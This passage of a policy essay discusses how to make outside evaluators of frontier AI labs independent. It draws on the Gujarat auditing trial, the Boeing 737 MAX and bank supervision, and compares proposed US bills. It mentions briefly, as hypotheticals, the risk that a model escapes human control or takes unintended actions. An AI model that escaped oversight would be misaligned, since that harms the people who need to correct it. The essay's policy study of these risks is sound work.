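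Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a good investigation from a poor one, and companies can get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators" (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Published evidence also lets other labs copy safety methods that work, and gives a say to scientists who don't profit from faster development. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of this standard.

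A second reviewer with legal authority to see the redacted material could check some of what the public cannot, without revealing it to rivals. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. A committee with technical staff could then say whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether trade secrecy required each cut.

### What would make the accord's auditors more than consultants?

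A consultant works for the client, while an auditor works mainly for people who cannot see inside the company. Under the White House Accord, six companies promised to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, which could cover either role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the access it gives METR partly in light of that promise. It also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

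Anthropic sensibly wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company they examine and don't depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward fit for these criteria. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, so it earns money when other companies adopt the product. This gives it a reason to want Claude to look safe, though it may still do honest work.

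Financial auditing went through a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then barred audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. To be more than consultants, the accord's auditors would need:

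- a term of appointment that the lab can't cut short because it dislikes a finding;
- a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and no other business with the lab;
- a written right to see unreleased models and internal records, with any refusal made public;
- a right to publish conclusions and the main evidence, with someone other than the lab settling disputes over redactions;
- a duty on the lab to fix a serious problem or explain publicly why it hasn't.

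Outside auditors would also need a standard to audit against. Cotra doubts that anyone can yet verify the labs' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there is no settled way to measure the danger. An auditor could check a lab against its own safety framework, but the lab sets the thresholds in that framework. Until standards improve, Cotra thinks outside investigators should put more effort into producing evidence than into certifying compliance.

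### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from polluting factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many of them to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial with the regulator.

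The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a practice known as back-checking.
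- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine airborne dust, when the real figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts. Many auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from selecting more honest auditors.

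The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the other two. It also tested a case in which companies paid their auditors directly. METR takes no fee, so the result applies less to METR than to a paid firm that hopes a lab will hire it again.

Back-checking works only partly for AI. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark, recount a survey or go through a sample of a lab's incident logs, just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney. METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer was a back-check of this kind. But nobody can measure the chance that a future model will escape human control, and two honest evaluators may disagree about it. Random assignment would also be difficult because there are only a few frontier labs and a few organisations able to examine them.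 A public body could still choose each lab's evaluator and rotate evaluators between labs every few years.

Gujarat's auditors were private, but the law required the audits and the regulator could shut down a plant. The factories cleaned up because honest reports reached a regulator that could punish them. Better-paid, randomly assigned auditors of AI labs might report just as truthfully, but their reports might not change what the labs do if no regulator has similar power.

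### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, checking and approving designs on its behalf. Until the 2000s, the FAA appointed many of these employees, and they reported directly to it. Under a later system, Boeing chose and managed them, with FAA oversight.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Before both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in the plane's development, and the FAA officials who judged pilot training did not fully understand the change. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the company considered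 potentially catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure from the company.

Part of the case for delegation is practical. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also understood the aircraft better than the regulator did. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reforms but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do the delegated work, and prohibited companies from interfering with that work.

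The closest parallel in AI to Boeing's certifiers is the internal checking team that each company promised under the accord. Its members will know the models well, but the lab will control their careers. METR's six staff are more independent because they have a different employer, though sharing an office for years with the people they examine could still make them more sympathetic to those people.

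The late change to MCAS also shows why the timing of an evaluation matters. Labs keep training and adjusting models after outsiders have tested them, so evaluators should specify which version their verdict covers, and labs should have to report important changes. Aviation also had stronger oversight to begin with, because the FAA had binding safety standards and could refuse to let the 737 MAX fly. Delegation weakened that system, but the labs' evaluators have no comparable system to back them.

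### Reforms compared

Pooled funding would pay evaluators centrally, as in Gujarat. Each lab would pay a levy into a fund, and a body that the labs don't control would choose and pay the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue would bring in about $50 million, five times what Congress gives CAISI. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a lab that could stop paying would regain much of its influence. New York already funds its new AI office in a similar way.

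Legal protection would help researchers whom nobody appoints. Many labs' terms of service forbid users to attack a model's safeguards, and a researcher who does so may lose an account or be sued. In March 2024 more than 300 people asked labs in an open letter to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. A law could make that protection a right. Protected outsiders can publish freely and have no relationship with a lab to preserve, but they see only what any customer can see, so they could not have discovered the acceleration that METR found in unreleased models.

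In his September essay, quoted by Gyges, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges objected that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, unlike METR's staff. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this objection. In it he calls for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and for government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give evaluators time to examine the model before it speeds up the lab's research, whereas METR's findings came months later. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

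Banking also shows that legal powers only work if supervisors use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, who had found many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to fix them.

Members of Congress have made three proposals that would give the government the final say. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

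- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but developers would have less idea in advance of what they had to achieve.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

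| Reform | Tests it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Who appoints and who pays | No new access or power to stop a model |
| Protection for outside researchers | What they may publish | They see only released models |
| METR's arrangement with Anthropic | What it can see | The lab can end it and redact evidence |
| Amodei's plan | What evaluators see; what government can stop | Supervisors may be slow to act |
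| FRONTIER Act | What government can stop | No binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | What government can stop | Approval at release comes after any internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | What government can see and stop | An 18-month wait for most measures |

The SAFE AI Act most resembles bank supervision and would do the most to improve evaluators' access. An evaluator inside a lab could see a model before its release and could notice if the model was already doing the lab's research. But under all three proposals, the regulator would belong to the department that promotes American AI exports, and after CAISI's experience in 2026, its staff would have reason to worry about political pressure. Private evaluators, paid from a pool and with their own right to publish, could work alongside government evaluators and make it harder for officials to suppress a finding.

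### Do private evaluators need government?

One objection to relying on private evaluators is that only government has the necessary classified information and legal powers. This is largely right for weapons, because some tests require classified information, though a private group such as SecureBio can test whether a model gives dangerous biological advice.

For other dangers, companies hold the confidential information that evaluators need. METR needed access to Anthropic's benchmark scores, training records and staff, none of which requires a security clearance. A government tester without the same access would have learned less. Private evaluators can also investigate subjects that officials would rather avoid, such as whether an American lab is moving too fast.

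Outside evaluators have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and later probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An organisation of 35 people that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target for spies, and government could help by setting security standards and paying part of the cost.

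The stronger part of the objection is that outside evaluators lack legal force. METR can publish a warning, but it can't demand a document, compel a witness or delay a model. Evaluators don't need those powers themselves, just as Gujarat's auditors didn't need the power to close factories, but someone else must hold them and be willing to act on an unwelcome report. METR already works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine a lab, so in Europe, at least, a private evaluator's evidence could reach a regulator with the power to act on it.
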